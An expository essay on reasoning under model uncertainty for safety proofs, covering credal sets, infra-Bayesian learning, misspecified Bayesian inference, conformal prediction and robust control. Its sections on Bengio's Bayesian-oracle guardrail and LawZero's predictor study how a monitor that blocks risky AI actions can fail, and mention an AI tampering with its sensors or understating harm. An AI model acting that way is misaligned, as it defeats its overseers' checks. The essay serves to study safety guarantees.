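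The general definition of a world model in the first section assigns a set of distributions to each state and action, so it is rectangular by default. The modeller can avoid this by making the share of damp days part of the state, but the controller can't observe it, and planning with hidden states is also hard. A rectangular set exaggerates the uncertainty, but for a safety proof this errs on the side of caution, because a rectangular set that contains the shared-parameter model over-approximates it.

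Suppose engineers estimate the set from data, using a method that captures the true transition probabilities 95% of the time. Grand-Clément notes that the resulting policy then achieves its computed worst-case value at least 95% of the time.

### Trouble with learning

A controller should also learn from its observations. The obvious way to update a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to each member separately, works less well than one would hope.

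Suppose the floor is wet with a known probability of 0.5. The cart has a moisture sensor, but somebody may have wired it backwards, in which case it always gives the wrong reading. The probability $c$ that the wiring is right is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the sensor reads "wet", then by Bayes' rule the probability that the floor is wet is $c$, so a precise 0.5 has widened to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. If it reads "dry", the probability that the floor is wet is $1-c$, which has the same range. Either reading appears to leave the controller with less information than before.

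This is called dilation. The sensor example is a variant of a coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, who took dilation as evidence against imprecise beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reasonable defence of them. If the members of a committee disagree about the wiring but agree about the floor, the reading will make them disagree about the floor too, though none of them has made a mistake. The two possible readings also produce different sets of probabilities, even though the interval for "wet" is the same. Even with this defence, the Bayesian theorem that free information never lowers expected utility does not fully hold for imprecise beliefs.

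To see how it can hurt, suppose that driving earns 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, while waiting always earns 4. Before the reading, the plan "drive whatever the sensor shows" is worth 5 for every value of $c$. Driving only on a "dry" reading is worth $2 + 5c$, which could be as low as 2.5, and driving only on a "wet" reading has the same worst case. Always waiting is worth 4, so the best plan is to drive whatever the sensor shows.

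Whatever the sensor then reads, the probability that the floor is dry could be as low as 0.1. Driving then has a worst-case value of 1, so the controller abandons its plan to drive and waits. It ends up with 4, when it would have got 5 by ignoring the sensor.

Making decisions one at a time causes a related problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has a worst case of −10, so an agent that considers each bet separately refuses both, although together they pay 5 for certain.

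Evidence may not change a very wide set of probabilities. If the probability of a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1, applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set returns the same range after any ordinary evidence. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, uses this to argue against representing total ignorance by the full interval. Walley's answer to this problem was that evidence can still change a range that stops slightly short of 0 and 1.

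### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that keeps the sets and the worst case but changes the update rule. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented it in 2020 in a series of posts beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They mainly wanted to do without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses a learner considers. Bayesian guarantees usually need this assumption, and a later section shows what can go wrong without it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that realizability is hopeless for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent.

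The solution is to let a hypothesis be a partial specification, which describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. For a household robot, a hypothesis might give precise probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for what people do. In Kosoy's toy example about traffic lights, the residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. A hypothesis fixes the expected total number of trips but not how they divide between the two, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Formally, a hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to each action $x$. It is true if the actual distribution of outcomes is always in that set, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

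To stop plans from reversing, the theory adds one number to each distribution. An affine measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$ of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b$. It gives a payoff $f$ the value

$$\lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b,$$

and the agent judges a plan by the lowest value over a set of such pairs. When the agent observes an event $L$, each pair changes by the rule

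$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr).$$

Here $\mu L$ is the part of $\mu$ in which $L$ happened, without rescaling. The last term is the expected payoff $g$ from the histories that the observation ruled out. The update adds this payoff to the offset, whereas Bayes' rule discards it.

Suppose the sensor from the earlier example reads "wet", and the agent had planned to drive regardless. For a given $c$, the offset is the value of the ruled-out "dry" branch, which is $5c$: the sensor had a probability of one half of reading "dry", the floor would then have been dry with probability $c$, and driving on a dry floor earns 10. In the "wet" branch, driving contributes $5(1-c)$, for a total of 5 whatever $c$ is. Waiting contributes 2, for a total of $2 + 5c$, which may be as low as 2.5. Driving has the better worst case, so the agent drives, as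 planned.

The values of $c$ that make driving look bad after a "wet" reading are the same ones for which driving would have gone well after a "dry" reading. The offset keeps nature from using a different $c$ in each branch. A final step rescales the whole set so that a sure payoff of 1 is again worth 1. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of plans. If all the uncertainty is ordinary probability, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

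The drawback is that the agent can't update on the evidence alone. It must also account for what it would have done, and what reward it would have received, in situations that never arose. This is easy to track with one sensor and two readings, but a real machine would need a compact way to do it.

The theory measures learning by regret, which is how far the learner's total reward falls short of a benchmark. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, then over $T$ rounds

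$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_P[r].$$

The benchmark $V^*$ is what an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not nature's choices within it. This is deliberately less demanding than comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy point out that in some of these problems, regret against hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

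The guarantee is stronger than the less demanding benchmark suggests. A learner with low regret against every hypothesis in its class does about as well as the best result that any true hypothesis in the class guarantees. If the split between beach and cinema happens to be stable, and some hypothesis in the class describes it as stable, the learner benefits from that stability.

### From theorems to a first learner

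Most of the results so far concern bandit problems. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called "arms", and sees an outcome. Its choices don't change the state of the world for later rounds. Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis introduced the version with credal sets. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, the thesis gives an algorithm whose regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The result covers the traffic lights example and a doctor who adjusts drug doses for a patient with three symptoms, one of which nobody can predict.

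Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to a much broader class of problems, including ones with states. They characterise which hypothesis classes an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than $T^c$ over $T$ episodes, for some $c < 1$. For a robust decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, they prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. The result shows that the data would be sufficient for learning, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient, so it does not show that a computer could learn from the data in reasonable time.

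*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presents the first working implementation, an agent for small problems without states. The agent stores only the corner points of its set of affine measures, which is enough because the update never creates new corners. It was first given a single affine measure and tested on four ordinary two-armed bandits. Its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

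In the second test by Aryal and colleagues, each arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability that can change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Some of the classical agents chose the first arm because each had a prior concentrated on one corner of the permitted region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

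Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent followed the best policy, leaving the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. But it knew all the rules in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

The most informative experiment is a bandit problem with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world, the arms carry no other risk. In a "risky" world, each pull of the better arm may also bring a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves the probability of being in a risky world unspecified, while the Bayesian agents start with a specific value for it.

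| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

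The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of a trapped arm. Under those assumptions, the better-paying arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. So a Bayesian who thinks a risky world is even 5% likely will also avoid that arm, after working out which one it is. The agent that failed had started out 99% sure the world was safe.

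The latest result comes from *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), published in October with partial funding from ARIA. The paper gives the first learner for such a problem that both runs in polynomial time and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on that growth rate. In the paper's setting, the arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the chosen arm to the average outcome.

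The learner starts by assuming that nature has a small set of options, and picks the arm with the best worst case among them. If the average outcome falls outside what that set allows, the learner enlarges the set. It needs to do this only about $\log T$ times. The first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, found how to reduce this to order $\sqrt{T}$ by having the learner drop an arm as soon as the evidence against its current set is strong enough.

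Slight generalisations make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes range over a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. This result is discouraging because a simplex is the natural shape when the list of possible outcomes is finite. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the arms range over a general shape with flat faces, or with a slightly richer kind of equation. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

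These results are still far from a usable world model. The efficient learner has no states, so it couldn't represent even the cart, whose distance and speed carry over from one second to the next. The results that do include states apply only when the list of states is finite. Somebody must also write down a class of hypotheses that contains at least one true one, although being right about the total number of trips is much easier than being right about every driver.

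Low regret also does not guarantee safety, because a learner can keep its total shortfall within the limit while making a few terrible mistakes early on. In the mostly risky setting of the trap experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent still had a catastrophe in 4% of runs. Robust Markov decision processes are much closer to practical use for a proof about a given controller, because they require no learning while the machine runs.

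### Would a better prior do?

Many Bayesians would say that this machinery is unnecessary, because someone unsure which model is right can put a prior over the models. Such a prior doesn't distinguish the two urns in the first bet, but it does reflect the ignorance about urn II in how quickly the probability changes with evidence. If every number of red balls in urn II is equally likely, drawing a red ball and putting it back raises the probability that the next ball is red from 50% to about 67%. For urn I, the probability stays at 50% after the same draw.

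The same reply applies to the loading bay. If the engineers consider every failure probability between 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely, the average is 0.2, the short cut has an expected loss of 2, and a Bayesian also takes the long way. The mistake was to treat 0.12 as the average. If 0.12 really is the average after the engineers have fairly considered all the possibilities, it is hard to see why the cart should avoid the short cut.

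But a prior over models reduces to a single probability when it is time to act, so it can't reproduce Ellsberg's prices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A Bayesian may answer that the prices are a mistake. Choosing the prior is a more serious difficulty. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but there may be almost none about a rare accident, and then the prior largely determines the result. In the trap experiment, changing the prior from 99% to 1% raised the catastrophe rate from 4% to 65%.

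Someone also has to choose the set, and this is the weak point of the worst-case rule. It is unclear why the failure probability should stop at 0.3 rather than at 0.14, where the decision would flip. The rule also ignores how likely each member of the set is. Evidence from ten thousand trips for a failure probability of 0.12 makes no difference as long as 0.3 stays in the set, and adding a single far-fetched model in which the short cut always fails sets the upper expectation at 10.

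Modellers can soften this by dropping the members that predicted the evidence very badly, or by giving each member a reliability score. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also mix the two kinds of uncertainty, using weights where there are grounds for them and a bare set elsewhere, as Aryal and colleagues' agent did in the trap experiment. All of these methods reintroduce some judgement of likelihood, which is probably unavoidable.

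The case for sets is stronger for a safety proof than for decisions in general. An average over a prior assures only people who share that prior, while a bound over a set holds for anyone who accepts that the set contains the truth. The bound needn't determine the decision, because the engineers can report that the short cut's loss is 1.2 at their best guess and at most 3, and leave the choice to whoever would bear the losses from failures.

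## What goes wrong when every candidate model is false?

A bound over a set of models is only as reliable as the belief that one of them is true. When none is true, statisticians call the set misspecified, and sets of models of the physical world usually are. Bayes' rule does not reveal misspecification, because it compares the candidates only with one another, and their probabilities add up to one however bad they all are.

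### The least bad model

With enough data, Bayesian updating usually favours the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If $p$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $q$ is the model's, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the average gap per observation between the log-probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to what actually happens. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on the set of closest candidates. If that set has several members, the posterior need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger families of models.

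The closest model overall may be a poor one for the question at hand. Suppose the warehouse cart is late on half its trips, and its brakes fail on one trip in 1,000, independently of lateness. Model A gets lateness right but puts the brake failure rate at one in 10,000. Model B gets the brakes right but puts lateness at 55%. The divergence is about 0.0014 for A and 0.0050 for B, so over 10,000 trips the log-odds move towards A by about 36 on average. A Bayesian who began undecided is then almost certain of A, even though it understates brake failures tenfold. The updating worked correctly, because A predicts the whole record better, but a safety proof depends on the brake failure rate.

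### Near-certainty from a fair coin

A learner that starts undecided between two false models can become nearly certain of one, even when both are equally close to the truth. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows this with a fair coin and two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Each head adds $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ to the log-odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log-odds therefore take a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, that distance is about 100 steps, or 40 units, which means odds of more than $10^{17}$ to one in favour of one of the models.

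The learner is nearly certain of one false model, although the flips give no real evidence for preferring it to the other. Yang and Zhu calculate that after 10,000 flips, only about 9% of datasets leave the posterior between 1% and 99%. That share shrinks with more flips, and the learner will eventually switch to being just as certain of the other model.

If the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, and with enough flips its posterior probability approaches 100%. But after 1,000 flips, the worse model still has a posterior above 99% in about 15% of datasets. Yang and Zhu suspect that this explains why Bayesian methods often give evolutionary trees a probability close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same data support conflicting trees.

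Having a good candidate on the list may not help. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated a quantity that depended on four inputs plus noise. Their candidates were standard linear models with up to 50 or 100 inputs, and included the correct formula. The only false assumption was that the noise is equally large everywhere. In fact, half the data points had no noise and lay exactly on the line the learner was supposed to find.

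Because of these easy points, standard Bayes moved to models with more and more irrelevant inputs as the data accumulated, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50. This trend strongly suggests that it would never recover with unlimited inputs. It fails because an average over many complicated models can imitate the uneven noise better than any single candidate can. Bayes' rule therefore gives these models more weight, even though this makes predictions of the quantity itself worse.

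### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to weaken the influence of the data. A tempered or generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\pi(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\, f(\text{data} \mid \theta)^{\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner never learns from the data. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ by going through the data in order. At each step, it measures the average error in predicting the next observation with a single model drawn at random from the current posterior. It adds up these errors for each $\eta$ and keeps the $\eta$ with the lowest total. This penalises a posterior spread over models that disagree. In the experiments, SafeBayes did nearly as well as standard Bayes when the assumptions were true and far better when they were false.

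But tempering still relies on some candidate being good enough. SafeBayes is designed to converge to the candidate with the least divergence, so it would still favor model A over model B. A moderate learning rate doesn't solve the coin problem either. With $\eta = 0.4$, the log-odds after 10,000 flips are typically 16 away from zero, so the learner still gives one false model odds of about ten million to one.

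### A term for the model's own error

Engineers who fit a simulator to measurements can instead admit in the equations that the simulator is wrong. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a method that, in its simplest form, describes a measurement $z$ at setting $x$ as

$$z(x) = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the simulator, $\theta$ is its unknown physical constants, and $\delta$ is the discrepancy between the simulator and reality. Because the discrepancy is an unknown function, it gets its own prior, usually one that favours smooth curves.

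Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tested this in 2014 on an imaginary machine. Its simulator is $\theta x$, where $x$ is the effort put in and $\theta$ is the machine's efficiency. The true $\theta$ is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction and delivers $0.65x/(1 + x/20)$. If the analyst leaves out the discrepancy term $\delta$ and measures efforts up to 4, the estimate of $\theta$ settles near 0.57, and more data make the analyst more confident in that wrong value.

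With a discrepancy term and a vague prior, predictions within the measured range came out right, but the analysis still did not recover the true efficiency. The measurements reveal only the sum of $\theta x$ and $\delta(x)$, and many pairs give the same sum. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only after they put realistic knowledge about the discrepancy into the prior, for example that friction has no effect at zero effort and always reduces the output. The method therefore needs knowledge of how the simulator fails, which is often what its builders lack. This matters most outside the measured range. At an effort of 10, the line with slope 0.57 gives 5.7, while the real machine delivers 4.3. (A later section covers how engineers measure such mismatches.)

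### Planning for a neighbourhood of models

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from an estimated distribution $\hat P$ and prepares for every distribution near it. It chooses the action $a$ that solves

$$\min_a \; \max_{Q:\; d(Q,\hat P)\,\le\,\rho} \; E_Q[\text{loss}(a)].$$

This is the worst-case rule from the previous section, with a set shaped like a ball around the best estimate. The radius $\rho$ is an assumption about how far the truth may lie from that estimate, and the distance $d$ determines which distributions fall within that radius. If $d$ is the divergence $D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)$, a ball of radius just over 0.02 around the 0.6 coin includes the fair coin. But no finite radius includes a distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome to which $\hat P$ gives probability zero.

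The Wasserstein distance avoids that problem. It is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort means the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose the cart stopped exactly one metre from the wall in every recorded run. A radius of 10 centimetres allows every stop to shift by 10 centimetres, but it also allows one stop in ten to shift by a metre, so the cart may reach the wall on 10% of runs. To bring that worst case down to one in a million, the radius would have to be one micrometre, and nobody knows the distribution of a cart's stopping distances that well.

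If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, statisticians can calculate a radius $\rho$ that contains that distribution with, say, 95% confidence, and the radius shrinks as data accumulate. No such formula exists for next year's floor, so somebody has to choose $\rho$ by judgement.

### Error bars that don't need a true model

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, puts error bars around the predictions of any model, true or false. For example, a model that predicts the cart's stopping distance can be tested on 99 runs that weren't used to build it, and the 99 prediction errors sorted from smallest to largest. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The error is therefore no larger than the 95th on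 the list with probability at least 95%. If the 95th error is 30 centimetres, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 30 centimetres. A bad model has larger errors and so a wider interval, but the interval still contains the true stopping distance with probability at least 95%.

The 95% is an average over conditions, though. Suppose one run in ten takes place on a wet floor. If the intervals always hold on a dry floor but only half the time on a wet one, they have exactly the promised coverage. If the floor is wet on every run for a month, coverage falls to 50%. Analysts can correct for this shift by giving more weight to the old runs on wet floors, but they need to know how much more common wet floors have become. A new controller can also cause a shift, since it may drive the cart at speeds that were rare in the old runs.

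In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the intervals after every miss and narrowing them slightly after every success. The long-run share of misses then approaches its target no matter how the data change. This guarantee is useful for weather forecasting, but less so when the first miss is a crash. Rare events are a problem even when the data don't change. An interval that misses at most once in a million runs requires at least 999,999 calibration runs, and with fewer the method returns an infinite interval.

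### A cautious bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, combine Bayesian learning with worst-case reasoning. They want a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action an AI proposes and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right. If the committee instead uses the estimate of its most worried member, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one. But a large enough committee always includes somebody who expects disaster, so it must admit only members whose theories are reasonably plausible.

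To make this precise, rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the plausible set $I_t^\alpha$ at time $t$ if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. If $\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*, x, \text{data}) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I_t^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, x, \text{data})$$

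at every time $t$ and for every action $x$. The proof shows that when the data come from $\tau^*$, the inverse of its posterior probability does not rise on average. The chance that this posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$, and until it does, $\tau^*$ keeps its seat. The data need not be independent, so the AI's own earlier actions may influence them.

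If the true theory has no prior weight, no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues use the fair coin to show that the posterior may then never converge. The same example also breaks the bound. If heads is the harm and $\alpha$ is 0.01, then after 10,000 flips the guardrail no longer considers the 0.6 theory in about 46% of datasets. In those datasets, it reports a risk of 40% when the true risk is 50%.

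Their experiment favored the method by including the true theory among the candidates. An agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and any reward above a threshold blew up the machine. All 1,024 strings started out equally likely, so a 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was that small, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, and the agent was safe but collected little reward. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail rarely intervened, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. Even if a guardrail limits the risk of an explosion to 10% per action, the chance of one within 25 actions can reach 93%.

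Some theories can't be told apart even with plentiful data. "Harm occurs" and "the sensors record harm" predict the same observations as long as the sensors work. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories probably stay in the plausible set. An AI whose guardrail treats sensor tampering as harm could then avoid tampering even the first time.

Bengio and colleagues say that overcaution, the amount of computation needed for the posterior, and errors in approximating it are open problems. They also suggest using theories that describe only part of the world, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do.

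### LawZero's later work

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing a "Scientist AI", meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents its main technical argument so far. The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data record most human text as "this person claimed X" instead of "X", so that a false claim does not enter as a fact. The guardrail now uses the average over theories with a conservative threshold, instead of relying on the plausible theory that gives the highest estimate of risk.

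The new theorem bounds the probability of a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. The bound is $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The researchers argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. But they can't compute either number in practice. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

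The paper still requires a correct model among the candidates. It defends this assumption on the grounds that the candidates include computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. This makes the assumption much more believable, but the true theory gets very little prior weight, because the prior favours short programs exponentially. If the weight halves with each extra bit, a true theory of only 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, starts with a weight of around $10^{-30}$. Under the 2024 bound, the plausible set would then have to include theories with even less posterior probability than that, and some of them would predict disaster from almost any action.

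The 2026 theorem avoids this difficulty by measuring harm with the posterior rather than the truth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may be mistaken and that they leave out harm from honest mistakes. In the coin example, a perfectly trained predictor could report a 40% chance of heads with almost no doubt and still be honest by the paper's definition.

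## How much unmodeled behaviour can a guarantee absorb, and what does the caution cost?

Control engineers routinely work with inaccurate models. In robust control, they prove that a controller works for every machine that differs from the model by no more than a stated amount.

Feedback means measuring what a machine does and using the measurement to correct it, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. A feedback loop is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if the corrections make them grow, as when a driver on ice steers too hard against each skid. Feedback can reduce the need for an accurate model, since a thermostat can hold a temperature without any information about the insulation. But it also sends every error round the loop again, so a detail that hardly matters in a slow machine can make a fast one unstable. Engineers use the term "unmodeled dynamics" for behaviour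 that a model leaves out, such as a motor's lag or the bending of a robot arm.

### Optimal and adaptive controllers

From the late 1950s, theorists developed design methods that guaranteed a stable and even optimal controller, provided that the model was accurate enough. In the best-known method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a Kalman filter estimates the machine's full state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule computes the optimal correction for that state. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, report that LQG disappointed engineers who tried it on realistic problems. In one classified study, the controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas.

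If the feedback rule has access to the full state, it keeps the loop stable as long as the actuator delivers more than half the expected force. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this tolerance can vanish once a designer adds the Kalman filter. In his example, which has only two state variables, an actuator about 6% stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable under moderate settings, and an excess of one part in a million is enough under extreme ones. Designers therefore have to check each LQG controller's margin for error, because its optimality doesn't guarantee any.

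Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings while they run, so engineers need to know less about the machine beforehand. By around 1980, theorists had proved several such schemes stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out that all the proofs assume facts about a machine's fastest responses that nobody knows for a physical machine. They simulated a machine with a fast, well-damped response that the model left out. The controller had to hold the output constant despite a disturbance that oscillated 1.3 times a second. The output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

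These schemes change each setting at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal. An oscillation that the controller can't remove appears in both the error and the signal, and their product usually has a non-zero average, so the setting keeps drifting in one direction. Halving the disturbance only slows the drift, so that failure takes about four times as long. A long uneventful test is therefore poor evidence of safety.

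Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Nearly thirty years passed before *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, presented a solution for linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. The solution includes a firm limit on how far the settings may move.

### A delay of a tenth of a second

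Suppose the warehouse cart has to stop at a charging point. Its controller commands a speed of $k$ times the remaining distance. If $k$ is 10 per second, it commands 1 m/s when the cart is 10 centimetres away. Engineers call this loop an integrator with gain $k$, because position is the running total, or integral, of speed. In the model, the distance shrinks smoothly for every positive $k$, and a larger $k$ makes it shrink faster. But the real cart responds to each command 0.1 seconds late, a delay the model leaves out.

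The simplest way to bound the effect of such an omission is the small-gain condition. Split the loop into a known part $M$ and an unknown error $\Delta$, each stable on its own. Let $\|M\|$ and $\|\Delta\|$ be the largest factors by which they amplify an oscillation of any frequency. The loop is stable if

$$\|M\|\,\|\Delta\| < 1,$$

because a signal then comes back weaker after every trip round the loop.

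Measure the frequency $\omega$ in radians per second, so that $2\pi$ is one cycle per second. An oscillation of height 1 changes by at most $0.1\,\omega$ in a tenth of a second, so the delay causes an error no larger than that. The known part of the loop returns the error multiplied by $k/\sqrt{k^2+\omega^2}$. The product of the two is

$$0.1\,\omega \cdot \frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2+\omega^2}} \;<\; 0.1\,k,$$

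so the proof guarantees stability up to $k = 10$.

The true limit is higher than the simple bound. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025), a workshop lecture, finds that a loop of this kind with a gain of 1 stays stable with a delay of up to 1.57 seconds. Stability depends only on the product of gain and delay, so with a delay of 0.1 seconds the gain can go up to about 15.7. At exactly that gain, the cart swings back and forth forever, once every 0.4 seconds. An engineer who relies on the simple bound gives up about a third of the possible speed.

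Whether this is wasteful depends on what the engineer knows about the error. If they know only its size, 10 is the correct limit on $k$, because the proof covers every error no larger than $0.1\,\omega$, and some of these are worse than a delay. For example, a cart that first jumps back by 10 centimetres for every metre per second of commanded speed has an error of exactly $0.1\,\omega$, and its loop becomes unstable as soon as $k$ exceeds 10.

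Knowing more about the error raises the limit on $k$. A pure delay causes an error of exactly $2|\sin(0.05\,\omega)|$, which never exceeds 2. Putting this into the same condition guarantees stability for $k$ up to about 14.8, and using the fact that the error is purely a delay gives the full 15.7. The extra speed may be of little use, though, because with this delay the cart approaches the charging point without overshooting only if $k$ is below about 3.7. A sensible designer would therefore stay well under 10 anyway.

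NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), another lecture from the workshop, proves that the small-gain condition is exact when only the size of the model's error is known. If the condition fails, some error of the permitted size makes the loop unstable, and the proof constructs that error. In the lecture's example, the model may be wrong by 10% for slow motions and by much more for fast ones. A controller that reacts at up to 6 radians per second tolerates 3.3 times the assumed error. One that reacts at up to 30 radians per second scores well on a traditional measure of stability, but an error 70% as large as the assumed one makes the loop oscillate indefinitely. Engineers can put the constructed error into a detailed simulation and judge whether anything physical could cause it.

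### Using what is known about the errors

In a machine with several feedback loops, engineers often know where errors can enter, for example that each of two motors may be too strong or too weak but that neither affects the other. For such structured uncertainty, the small-gain condition is, in the words of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, "far from necessary". The structured singular value, written $\mu$, is a more precise measure. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

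$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \text{ has the given structure and } \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}}.$$

Here $M$ and $\Delta$ are matrices, and $\bar\sigma(\Delta)$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta$ can stretch a vector. The determinant is zero when a signal can persist in the loop without outside input. So $1/\mu$ is the size of the smallest error *of the permitted kind* that makes the loop unstable.

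The amount of error a guarantee can tolerate can depend heavily on the error's structure. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives an example where the tolerance is 2 if the same error affects every loop equally, but only 0.004 if commands in one loop can leak into another. Someone who knows the machine has to decide which description is right, because the mathematics applies to both.

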